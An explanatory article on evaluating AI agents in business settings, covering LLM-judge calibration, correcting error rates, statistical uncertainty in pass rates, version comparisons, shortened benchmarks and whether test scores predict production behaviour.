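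The first description of a task was often misleading. For example, a company that handles clinical data said it needed to convert Word documents to JSON. Meetings revealed that the agent would have to identify the phases of a trial, extract the rules that trigger each visit, match them to fields in a form and check the constraints. A test based on the original request could have given full marks to correctly formatted JSON that contained the wrong visit dates.

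Lu and colleagues cut long workflows into pieces that could stand alone, and they could not fully reproduce the software that agents use at work. They also broke experts' overall judgments into separate criteria, which they accept always loses information. They deliberately kept the requests vague, because clarifying everything would have removed much of what makes the work hard. The vagueness is realistic, but an employee can usually go back and ask what the client meant.

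The researchers also added a definition of success that the original request lacked. In one recruitment task, an agent reads 24 CVs and chooses six candidates, and the score depends on how well its list matches the company's actual interview decisions. No combination of model and agent software scored above 39 out of 100 on recruitment. The agents may have judged poorly, or the company's choices may have been partly arbitrary or relied on facts outside the CVs. Having a second recruiter choose from the same CVs would help separate these explanations. Until then, the score measures agreement with one company's past decisions, which is not quite the same as the ability to find good candidates.

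Several companies raised their standards during the project as agents improved. The same score therefore represents different levels of quality under the old and new criteria, even within one use case.

### How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

The harness prompts an LLM judge with the test case, the reply, a rubric, and often a reference answer. The rubric lists the criteria and what each grade requires. The judge returns a verdict, usually with a reason. Teams then calibrate the judge against experts' grades, as in the Airbnb example.

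The experts should grade without seeing the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether recommended titles exist in a shop's catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which biased people towards it. Judges also have known biases. They may score a reply higher because of its position in a comparison, because it is long, or because it resembles their own output.

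A judge can still agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Lu and colleagues had two experts check 1,000 of their judge's verdicts. Cohen's kappa was 0.69 between the experts, 0.70 between the judge and the stricter expert, and 0.78 between the judge and the more lenient one. The judge therefore seems to lean towards leniency. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6, which also had the highest overall score in the benchmark, so a preference for its own style could have raised its score.

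*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents that help maintain industrial machines, reports a less favourable figure. Agreement between the judge and human experts was 0.61, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 between the humans, on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites these numbers in an argument about using judges to rank agents. But in the original study, the humans and the judge were rating the quality of 30 test scenarios, not the performance of agents.

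The detailed results are also more mixed than the headline. Human agreement was 0.78 on how realistic a scenario was, 0.74 on whether its difficulty was suitable and 0.82 on whether its reference answer was correct. The judge's agreement with the human consensus was 0.55, 0.58 and 0.71. The judge came fairly close on correctness, which involves checkable facts, but did worse on realism and difficulty, which call for experience of the job. With 30 scenarios and a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, this is modest evidence that a judge may lack specialist knowledge. It does not show how well a judge would grade agents' answers.

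### When the rubric has no place for the failure

More recent evidence comes from an agent much like the bank's card agent. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They generated multi-turn test conversations and compared the automatic gate's results with a human review of the full transcripts. In one batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems. In another, it flagged none of 100 conversations, although reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects.

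The judge's rubric covered only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. Half of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers confirmed across all batches had no matching category. These included wrong items in the basket, orders that ignored the confirmation step and failures to account for an allergy.

The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. According to a keyword search, 114 of those notes described problems with the confirmation step or the basket, but the judge had filed 113 of them under brand voice. The company had given it an unsuitable form for recording such problems. None of the notes blocked anything, because the gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. The "one in five" in the paper's title is therefore a poor estimate of what a language model can detect.

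This could easily happen with a shared harness. A rubric for intent, tone and personal service might suit a simple question-and-answer product, but a busy team could reuse it for the card agent. The bank should run transcripts of a few known failures through the harness, such as a card order without an identity check, and confirm that each one blocks the release.

Scores can also change when the product stays the same. Patel and colleagues observe that a new judge model can change a ranking and a new judge prompt can change the scores. To detect this, the bank can keep a fixed set of replies with expert verdicts and grade them with both the old and new judges before it switches. Where a program can check the outcome, the bank may not need a judge. Patel and colleagues cite a verifier for the agent benchmark Gaia2 that compares an agent's actions with a human-written plan. On 450 hand-labelled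 attempts, the verifier accepted 95% of the successful ones, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were successful.

### Working out the true failure rate

Even a well-calibrated judge makes mistakes, and their effect on the score depends on how often the product fails. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge catches. Specificity is the share of good replies that it correctly passes. If a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good replies, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 95%. On average, 1,000 replies would produce these results:

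| | True failure rate 2% | True failure rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 20 | 200 |
| Real failures flagged | 16 | 160 |
| Good replies flagged | 49 | 40 |
| Reported failure rate | 6.5% | 20% |
| Share of flags that are real failures | 25% | 80% |

At a true failure rate of 2%, the judge reports more than three times as many failures as there are, because it wrongly fails a small share of the good replies, and these outnumber the real failures. At 20%, the reported rate is right only because 40 missed failures happen to balance 40 false alarms. If a team cut failures from 20% to 2%, the reported rate would fall only to 6.5%. With this judge, a card agent that never failed would score 95% on average, right at the bank's gate.

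If p is the true failure rate and q the reported one, the judge flags real failures and good replies in these proportions:

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first column, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.015 / 0.75, which is 2%. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply it to LLM judges and estimate the two error rates from a human-labelled sample.

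The correction fixes the total number of failures, but the bank still doesn't know which 16 of the 65 flagged replies are real failures. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge made eight errors in one direction and 16 in the other, yet the reported rate was off by only four percentage points because the errors partly cancelled. If a single serious failure is enough to block a release, a person needs to read the flagged conversations and a sample of the others.

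### Why each use case needs its own error rates

A judge's error rates can differ between products, so rates measured on one may not be valid for another. For example, the bank's judge might catch 80% of failures and pass 95% of good replies on the card agent, but catch only 60% of failures and wrongly flag 10% of good replies on contract answers. If 2% of the contract answers are really wrong, the judge will flag 11%. The formula corrects this to 2% with the contract assistant's own error rates, but to 8%, four times the true figure, with the card agent's.

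Real judges vary at least this much. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade two small models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The paper measured sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the correction formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For the judge Gemma 4 31B, this was 0.64 and 0.67 for the two models in mathematics, but in biology it was 0.53 for one model and 0.18 for the other. The same judge was therefore reasonably good or nearly useless at the same task, depending on the subject and on which model's answers it graded.

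This also matters when comparing versions of the same product. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, one biology comparison ranked the better model lower, with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out the correct result. A weak judge makes such mistakes worse because the correction formula then divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies any error in the rates. In some of Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. If the bank moves the card agent to a new language model, it should therefore check the judge again on the new model's replies.

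Measuring the rates takes more labels than a team might expect. At a 2% failure rate, 100 randomly chosen conversations contain about two failures, far too few to estimate how many the judge catches. In the catalogue study, the labelled sample for one catalogue contained only three titles that were not in it, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative. The ordering agent's gate is the extreme case because it flagged nothing, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, no formula can recover a failure rate from a signal that is always zero.

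The bank can collect enough failures from past incidents, complaints and replies that staff have deliberately made wrong. It should label these separately from a random sample of good replies, so that it has enough examples to measure each error rate. The collected failures must resemble those the product really makes, because a judge that catches every notice period of 9,000 days may still pass a plausible but wrong one taken from last year's contract.

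## How much certainty does a score or a passed gate give?

Even if the judge never made a mistake, the bank's scores would still be uncertain. The card agent passed 940 of its 1,000 test attempts, or 94%, and missed the 95% gate by ten attempts. The same agent might have passed the gate with 200 different customers in the suite, or on another run with the same ones. Fewer than a quarter of the harnesses that Zhao and colleagues surveyed can quantify this uncertainty, so teams often have to calculate it themselves.

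### What a pass rate estimates

The bank might want to know how well the card agent handles these 200 cases, or how well it would handle all the requests they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". Running the same cases more times can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as the bank likes, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about customers who are not in the suite, and a release decision mostly concerns those customers.

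Suppose the contract assistant answers 85% of 200 questions correctly, with one attempt at each. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 5 points, so the plausible range for generalized accuracy is roughly 80% to 90%. If the bank repeated the test with many fresh samples, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

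This calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample of those that staff ask, that they are independent of each other, and that every verdict is right. Test suites seldom meet the first condition because people choose cases deliberately. If 20 of the questions concern the same contract, they are not independent, and the real margin is wider. An unrepresentative suite is worse because it biases the score itself, and the margin does not reflect that bias.

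Repeated attempts need care too. Putting all 1,000 of the card agent's attempts into the formula gives a margin of 1.5 points, but the bank tested only 200 different situations. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work from Microsoft, separate the two sources of variation:

variance of the score = (variance between cases + average variance within a case / runs per case) / number of cases

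Running each case more times reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation within a case. The card agent's margin of error is about 1.5 points if every case has the same 94% chance of passing, and about 3.3 points if each case either always passes or always fails. The 95% gate is within the margin either way, so failing it is weak evidence that the agent's true pass rate is below 95%. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 attempts as independent tasks gave an estimate of 2.5 points.

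The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to weigh the number of test items and trials against their budget. For the same computing cost, the bank could run 1,000 different cases once each and be sure of the 1.5-point margin. But someone would have to write 800 more cases, and the bank couldn't tell from single runs which cases pass only some of the time.

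### What a mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues recommend a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. It assigns each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates them all together from the full table of results. A question that nearly every model gets wrong counts as hard, so the analysis can separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. When applied to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, the method usually gave narrower ranges for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did. But it needs more assumptions about how abilities and difficulties combine, and evaluators have to check them.

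NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set contained questions about small tables of data, and the other contained questions about whether logical arguments were valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. A team could therefore look for what makes certain table questions hard. The logic errors were more scattered, so a team would find fewer questions to focus on when trying to fix them.

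### Succeeding every time

A customer who loses a card wants the agent to work on that occasion, whatever its average success rate. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each of eight independent tries succeeds on all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). This figure applies to eight customers with randomly chosen requests if their conversations do not affect one another. For eight repeats of the same request, the agent must also have a 90% chance of success on every request. An agent that always succeeds on the same 90% of requests and always fails on the rest has the same average, but it would succeed eight times in a row on 90% of requests.

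Real agents fall between these extremes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at 500 software repairs, with ten runs for each agent and setting. One agent, built on the model Devstral 2, solved 63.5% of the tasks on an average attempt. It would solve an estimated 49.1% of them five times out of five, a measure known as pass^5. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, that share would have been about 10%. The bank therefore needs to measure repeated success and cannot calculate it from the average.

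Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which addresses NIST's separate draft on automated benchmarks, asks the agency to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an option. It points out that two agents can have the same accuracy even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time. A company can block or reroute tasks that always fail, but it cannot do that when the failures change from run to run.

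The comment is based on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The published version covers 15 models, one more than the comment cites, and corrects a mistake in the consistency calculation in an earlier preprint. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant problems from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service requests from τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them.

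Rabanser and colleagues measured outcome consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so consistency should be read alongside accuracy. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs.

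The study used two benchmarks and one agent scaffold for each, and its newest models date from April and May 2026, so its figures may not apply to the agents companies now deploy. Its advice to demand more reliability as an agent gains autonomy still seems sound, because a bank employee can look up the clause the contract assistant cites, but nobody checks the card agent's order before the card goes out.

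Some other studies report much steadier scores, but these are averages over a fixed set of tasks, which can stay steady while individual results change. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, reports standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points for two models' success rates over three complete runs. Lu and colleagues repeated their best configuration three times and reported an interval of plus or minus 1.83 points for its overall score. These figures leave out the uncertainty about tasks outside the set.

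A steady average can hide unsteady results. In *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, one agent's quality score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale over five identical runs. Yet 16 of the 32 test situations changed between pass and fail, while 15 passed every time and one failed every time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) ran five agents on 108 long professional tasks and sorted the scores into pass, partial and fail. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of tasks changed band over five runs. The bank should therefore keep the result of every attempt and list the cases that pass only sometimes next to the total.

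### When no test fails

Some gates allow no failures. Suppose the card agent goes through 300 test conversations, each with a different customer, and never orders a card before checking identity. The usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, but Milletarì and Kundu warn that this does not prove the true failure rate is zero. An agent that skips the check in 1% of conversations would still have about a 5% chance of passing, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

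The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of clean cases, gives the same answer. At that limit, about 1,000 cards would be ordered without a check in 100,000 conversations, though the actual number may be far lower. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean cases.

The rule assumes that the cases are an independent, random sample of the conversations the agent will have, and that the scorer catches every failure. A scorer that missed one failure in five would raise the limit to about 1.25%. If the agent always mishandles certain kinds of customer, running 60 cases five times each would not count as 300 cases, and the limit would be nearer 5%.

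The bank can learn more from 300 cases by using them to test the riskiest conversations. If all 300 customers are impostors and none gets a card, the upper limit on successful impersonations is about 1% of attempts. If one in 100 real conversations involves an impostor, 100,000 conversations would contain 1,000 attempts, and the limit would be ten stolen cards. This limit holds only if the test impostors are as resourceful as real ones. Real thieves also learn from each other, so a trick that works once may soon turn up in many conversations.

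### Comparing two versions

Most release decisions compare a new version with the current one. Suppose the current card agent passes 170 of 200 cases (85%) in a single run and the new version passes 178 (89%). If each version had been tested on a separate set of 200 cases, the margin of error on the four-point difference would be about 6.6 points, and the bank could not tell whether the new version was better.

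But both versions faced the same cases, so the bank can compare them case by case. Only the cases on which they disagree affect the comparison, so a very hard case that both fail drops out. Suppose the new version passes ten cases that the old one failed and fails two that the old one passed. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur about 4% of the time. The margin falls to about 3.3 points, which puts the improvement between 0.7 and 7.3 points.

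Pairing helps because the versions agree on most cases. If the new version had gained 25 cases and lost 17, the net gain would still be eight, but the margin would be about 6.3 points, almost as wide as with separate test sets. The method also assumes that the cases are independent and that the same scorer grades both versions. Luck in single runs creates extra disagreements, so it is better to run each case several times and compare pass rates. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, scores from ten runs of an unchanged agent on the same 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and settings. Setting the models' sampling temperature to zero, which should in theory make their output repeatable, did not eliminate this variation. If a team runs each version only once, a three-point gain may be noise.

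Milletarì and Kundu compared a language model before and after extra training on about 500 business tasks. On 98 retail tasks, the average pass rate rose from 64.0% to 67.9%, each with a standard error of about 4 points. The two error ranges overlap heavily, but the paired gain of 3.9 points had a standard error of only 0.8 points. A standard error that small probably reflects only the variation between runs on these 98 tasks, so the improvement on new retail requests is less certain.

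The averages also hid losses on some tasks. Across 104 banking-support tasks, the average rose by 14.5 points, but the pass rate fell on 28 of them. Before a release, someone should read the cases that got worse, especially any that involve identity or money.

### Many tests at once

A shared harness can test every product in a company on the same day, but each suite it runs adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose the bank has 50 AI use cases and reruns all their suites after a routine software update that doesn't change their behaviour. If each suite has a 5% chance of showing a decline by luck, the chance that none of them does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The bank will therefore get at least one false alarm about 92% of the time, with an average of two or three per rerun.

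The 92% assumes the alarms are independent. Suites that use the same judge or the same model service may raise false alarms together. The bank would then have more days with no alarms, but some days with a dozen.

The same problem arises inside a single suite. Milletarì and Kundu tested each of the 98 retail tasks separately and found a significant change in ten. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance alone would produce about five, so perhaps half of the ten are not real. In banking support they found 46 significant changes among 104 tasks, far too many to explain by chance.

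The bank could lower the false-alarm rate for each suite to 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 50 suites below 5%, but it would then miss more real declines. It would miss fewer if it instead reran any suite that raised an alarm and acted only if the alarm came back. If the reruns are independent, this reduces the chance of at least one false alarm from 92% to about 12%. The bank should not wait for a second failure when the agent orders a card without an identity check, because a single confirmed failure shows that the agent can do it.

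Repeated testing can also let a bad version through. If a version that should fail has a 20% chance of passing the gate by luck, a team allowed three attempts has a 49% chance of getting it released. The run record should therefore include failed attempts, and the bank should decide in advance how many attempts to allow.

### Running fewer questions

Large samples and repeated runs take time and money. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied how far Meta could shorten the tests for an analytics agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's main benchmark has 519 questions, and a full run takes about three hours. The study used records of 574 runs over 52 days, the first 287 to set up each shortcut and the other 287 to check how closely it matched the full score.

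They compared four ways of running only part of the benchmark:

- **Random subsets:** the harness draws questions at random and reports the share that pass.
- **Cached verdicts:** the harness skips questions that have almost always passed or almost always failed in the past week and reuses the usual verdict.
- **Fixed subsets:** the team sorts the questions by difficulty, estimated from past runs, divides them into equal groups and takes the middle question from each. Every later run uses the same questions.
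- **Adaptive tests:** the harness chooses each question according to the results so far, favouring those that the agent seems about equally likely to pass or fail. It then predicts the results of the questions it did not ask.

The average errors, in percentage points from the full score, were:

| Method | About 100 questions | About 200 questions | About 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached verdicts | 7.36 | 4.62 | 2.48 |
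| Random subsets | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| Fixed subsets | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
| Best adaptive test | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 |

With 200 questions, 38.5% of the full set, the best adaptive test, which modelled several kinds of ability, differed from the full score by 1.03 points on average. A simpler adaptive test with a single ability scale had an error of 1.37, barely better than a fixed subset. Caching estimated the full score poorly. It is also a poor way to catch regressions, because it skips questions that have always passed.

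The team nevertheless deployed fixed subsets of 100 to 400 questions. Meta's system runs questions in parallel, whereas an adaptive test must wait for each answer before choosing the next question. With a fixed subset, engineers also know the workload in advance and can compare versions question by question, as the paired comparisons above require. Giving up about 0.4 points of accuracy for these benefits seems reasonable.

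The fixed subsets also stayed accurate on 299 runs of five other groups of agents, with an average error of 1.47 points at 200 questions. Those agents answered questions from the same benchmark, so this does not show that the card agent and the contract assistant could share a subset. She and Lin recommend rebuilding the subset after any major change to the agent and running the full benchmark from time to time as a check.

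A shorter test is least suitable for rare, serious failures. By the rule of three, cutting the test from 519 cases without a failure to 200 raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 0.6% to 1.5%. The bank could use a subset for the card agent's overall score and still run every identity case before each release. She and Lin did not test how often using a subset instead of the full benchmark would change the release decision, and an average error of one point could easily matter for a version close to the threshold.

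The study used subsets to estimate the score on all 519 questions. If an agent passed 85% of the full set, that score would have a margin of error of about 3 points as an estimate for similar questions, even under ideal sampling. The study did not measure whether the agent's users got correct answers, so a subset could match the full score exactly and still misrepresent how often they did.

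## How well do test scores predict behaviour in production?

A test's predictive validity is how well its results predict a system's performance outside the test. Even a very precise score can have little predictive validity.

### What a proper test needs

To find out whether a test predicts production, a company needs a forecast made before release, the same measurement afterwards and enough systems to compare. Suppose the contract assistant answers 85% of its test questions correctly. Before release, the team writes down that it expects about 85% of live answers to be correct, because a team looking back can nearly always find some score that moved in the right direction. A month later, lawyers grade a random sample of live answers using the harness's criteria. Counting complaints instead would miss errors, because an employee who gets the wrong notice period usually doesn't know it.

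One release shows only whether one test score was close to the live result. After many releases, the bank can check whether test scores generally match live results, so that 85% offline means about 85% live, and whether versions with higher test scores also do better with customers. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between two versions, but a release gate with a fixed minimum score depends on test scores matching live results.

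The gate makes it harder to study whether test scores rank versions correctly, because the bank has no live results for the versions it held back. If every released version scored between 95% and 98%, the differences between them might be mostly noise. The correlation between scores and live results could then be close to zero even if the gate had kept out several bad versions.

OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations and the digital bank Nubank's comparison of offline and live results are closer to this standard than the most often quoted figures, which come from a survey, a misread citation and a competition.

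### Systems that passed and then failed

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations test AI systems before deployment, 61% said that, at least once in the previous 12 months, an agent or LLM feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that affected customers.

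Such failures were common among the companies that answered. But the survey gives no count of releases, so the 61% doesn't tell us the failure rate per release. If every organisation made 50 independent releases a year, it would correspond to a failure in about 2% of releases, and with five a year, about 17%. The figure also doesn't show that testing is useless, since companies that test less may have more failures.

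The 140 respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and people who have experienced a bad release may be more willing to answer questions about reliability. An earlier wave of the survey, which Machine Learning Times republished, found that 50% of organisations had experienced such a failure and a quarter had experienced more than one. The two waves calculated their percentages from different groups, so the difference between 50% and 61% does not show a trend.

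The August survey also asked whether companies make production changes based on automated test results alone. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% already allowed some production changes without human review or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. More respondents had the final say on buying AI in August than in July, but the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. Plumb therefore considers the shift meaningful and not simply a result of the different mix of respondents.

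The reported fall may not be real. The two surveys reached separate groups of people a month apart, and reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between them. Companies rarely change their tools that fast, so the two groups probably differed in ways other than job title. Even if the fall were real, it would reflect how much managers trust automated tests, which may have little to do with how well the tests predict behaviour in production.

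### Where the "37% gap" comes from

Many articles about enterprise AI repeat the claim that agents perform 37% worse in production than in the laboratory. A blog post by the company Firstsource, *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test*, calls this the central finding of a November 2025 paper that drew on production data from Amazon Web Services. That paper, Mehta's *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), introduced CLEAR, a framework that scores agents on cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability.

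Mehta ran six agents on 300 test tasks and put none of them into production, so the study did not measure the gap. For the 37%, Mehta cites an AWS report, *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024), but credits it to the wrong authors. That report contains no production data either.

Shu and colleagues compared a team of agents, led by a supervisor agent, with a single agent that had all the team's tools. They wrote 30 scenarios in each of three fields. Language models played the users, simulated the results of tool calls and judged whether each attempt had met its goals.

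| Field | Team of agents | Single agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Mortgages | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Software development | 90% | 53% | 37 points |

The 37-point difference in the last row is almost certainly the source of the famous figure. The team succeeded at 27 of 30 simulated software tasks, and the single agent at 16. Shu and colleagues wrote the pass criteria for the team and then adapted them for the single agent, which may have favoured the team. The result is modest evidence that splitting up the work helped with one generation of models, but it is not evidence about production.

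Mehta's CLEAR score had a correlation of 0.83 with experts' ratings of how ready agents were to deploy, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. The ratings came from fifteen people who lead AI deployments, each of whom looked at results on 40 tasks. They cared most about reliability, followed by compliance with policy and cost, all of which CLEAR includes and accuracy leaves out. The correlation suggests that CLEAR captures what such experts look for. Mehta's abstract says the score predicts success in production, but nobody checked the experts' ratings against how the agents performed there.

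The paper's overall scores also don't quite match its scores for six kinds of task. Combining the task scores gives about 73% for a specialised agent and 70.5% for one built on GPT-4, but the reported overall scores are 70.3% and 72.3% respectively, which reverses the agents' ranking.

The gap between test scores and production behaviour may well be large for many systems. No single percentage could describe it, because its size depends on how closely each company's tests resemble the work its system does.

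### When one test forecasts another

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) measured how well scores on a public test predicted scores on a hidden one, which is easier than predicting behaviour in production. The competition was for industrial maintenance agents, which handled jobs such as diagnosing faults in chillers. In the planning track, teams improved the prompts that turn a request into a plan, and in the execution track, they improved the code that carries out the plan. All teams used the same language model, Llama 3 70B.

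Only about two dozen of the competition's 149 registered teams earned a public score above zero. The organisers ran each team's best public entry in each track on 11 hidden scenarios, which involved types of equipment absent from the 11 public ones.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

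A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the entries in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. In planning, entries that did well in public also tended to do well on the hidden scenarios, but scores fell by 11 points on average. In execution, the average score barely changed, but the public order did not predict the hidden one. A test can therefore roughly predict the order of entries without predicting their average score, or the reverse.

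Part of the drop in planning is expected because only each team's best entry was picked. Teams had up to 50 attempts, and the best of many attempts usually owes part of its score to luck.

Thirteen teams are too few to support the conclusion by Patel, Shyalika and colleagues that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance. The 95% range for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so a moderate positive relationship remains possible. With only 11 scenarios, each is worth about nine points, and the public leader's fall from 72.7 to 45.5 is a difference of three scenarios. On a test that short, an entry with a true success rate of 50% would have a standard error of 15 points, so the rankings would have changed considerably even if the hidden scenarios had been of the same kind as the public ones.

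The final ranking also depended on how the organisers combined the scores. One component was supposed to count for 10%, but it had almost no effect because it was on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. Correcting the scale would have swapped the top two teams. The official winner came first in only 44% of 80 combinations of weights and scales. The bank could easily make the same mistake if it combines an LLM judge's grade out of five with a percentage from programmed checks.

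The hidden scenarios ran in the same controlled environment as the public ones, with the same model and scoring method, and no real engineer depended on the answers. Production differs from these tests in more than its scenarios, so a good correlation between public and hidden scores does not guarantee that the scores will predict live use well.

### Three checks on a company's own tests

*Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a June 2026 position paper with the same lead author as the competition study, argues that a leaderboard should reward results that carry over to new conditions. It cites the competition, whose execution result it treats as only suggestive, and a study that found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six agent benchmarks. Patel and colleagues ran no new experiments and acknowledge that they have no data linking rankings to outcomes in deployed systems, such as how often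 operators override an agent.

Their paper proposes three checks, which the bank could apply to several versions of the card agent:

| Check | Method | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out | Split the cases at random, keeping the same mix of types, and compare the rankings on the two parts | Rank the versions on 100 cases, then on the other 100 |
| Cross-subset | Rank on every type of case except one, then on that one, and repeat for each type | Rank on lost and stolen cards, then on damaged cards |
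| Perturbation | Change the wording or irrelevant details while keeping the right answer the same | Reword the request, change the customer's name or add a story about a holiday |

The held-out check is the easiest to pass, because the same people wrote both halves and have the same blind spots. Failing it is serious, since a ranking that changes between two random halves of a suite is unlikely to hold in production. The cross-subset check more closely resembles a product taking on new work. In PHMForge, the set of maintenance tests mentioned earlier, the pass rate was 84.1% on bearings and 42.7% on motors, although the scenarios had the same format.

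Suppose the bank has five versions of the card agent and runs the cross-subset check with damaged cards left out:

| Version | Lost and stolen cards | Rank | Damaged cards | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 1 | 88% | 2 |
| B | 94% | 2 | 90% | 1 |
| C | 91% | 3 | 84% | 3 |
| D | 89% | 4 | 76% | 5 |
| E | 85% | 5 | 80% | 4 |

If d is the difference between a version's two ranks and n is the number of versions, the rank correlation without ties is

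1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Four versions move by one place, so the sum of d² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. The order mostly holds, but the average score falls from 91% to 83.6%. A team that had tested only on lost and stolen cards would have chosen a good version but overestimated how well it would handle damaged cards.

With only five versions, two unrelated orders would still show a correlation of 0.8 or higher about 7% of the time by chance. The bank could add old versions and some with different language models or prompts, and it should repeat each case so that ranks don't depend on single runs. Patel and colleagues would count a correlation below 0.85 on at least two of the three checks as support for their view that rankings transfer poorly. That threshold is a judgement, and with a handful of versions the bank couldn't reliably tell 0.85 from 0.6.

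The perturbation check needs fewer versions, because the bank can compare each original case with its altered copy. If the card agent passes 48 of 50 original cases and 41 of the reworded ones, somebody should read the cases where the verdict changed. A person also has to confirm that the rewording did not change the right answer. A language model might produce "someone took my card" as a paraphrase of "My card has gone missing", although the two may call for different action.

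Patel and colleagues also sketch a single score for ranking agents. It starts with an agent's average result and subtracts penalties for changes in its rank between the checks and for the spread of its results across cases. They have not settled the weights. They measure spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the values one-quarter and three-quarters of the way up the sorted results. This works badly for pass-or-fail cases, because the range is zero for any agent that passes more than three-quarters of them and jumps to its maximum just below that point. The bank would learn more from the separate results than from the single score.

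*READY or Not* (2026) applies held-out testing to an agent together with the people who supervise it. For the card agent, one oversight policy might send every request for a new address to an employee, and another only those above a certain risk score. The framework measures the reliability and cost of each policy and selects the cheapest one that meets the company's target. It then tests that policy on held-out cases from the same workflow, because the policy may have done well partly by luck. According to the paper, systems that perform almost equally well on their own can need very different amounts of oversight to reach the same reliability.

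These checks cover only the situations that somebody has put into the tests, so none of them would make up for leaving out customers who have moved house.

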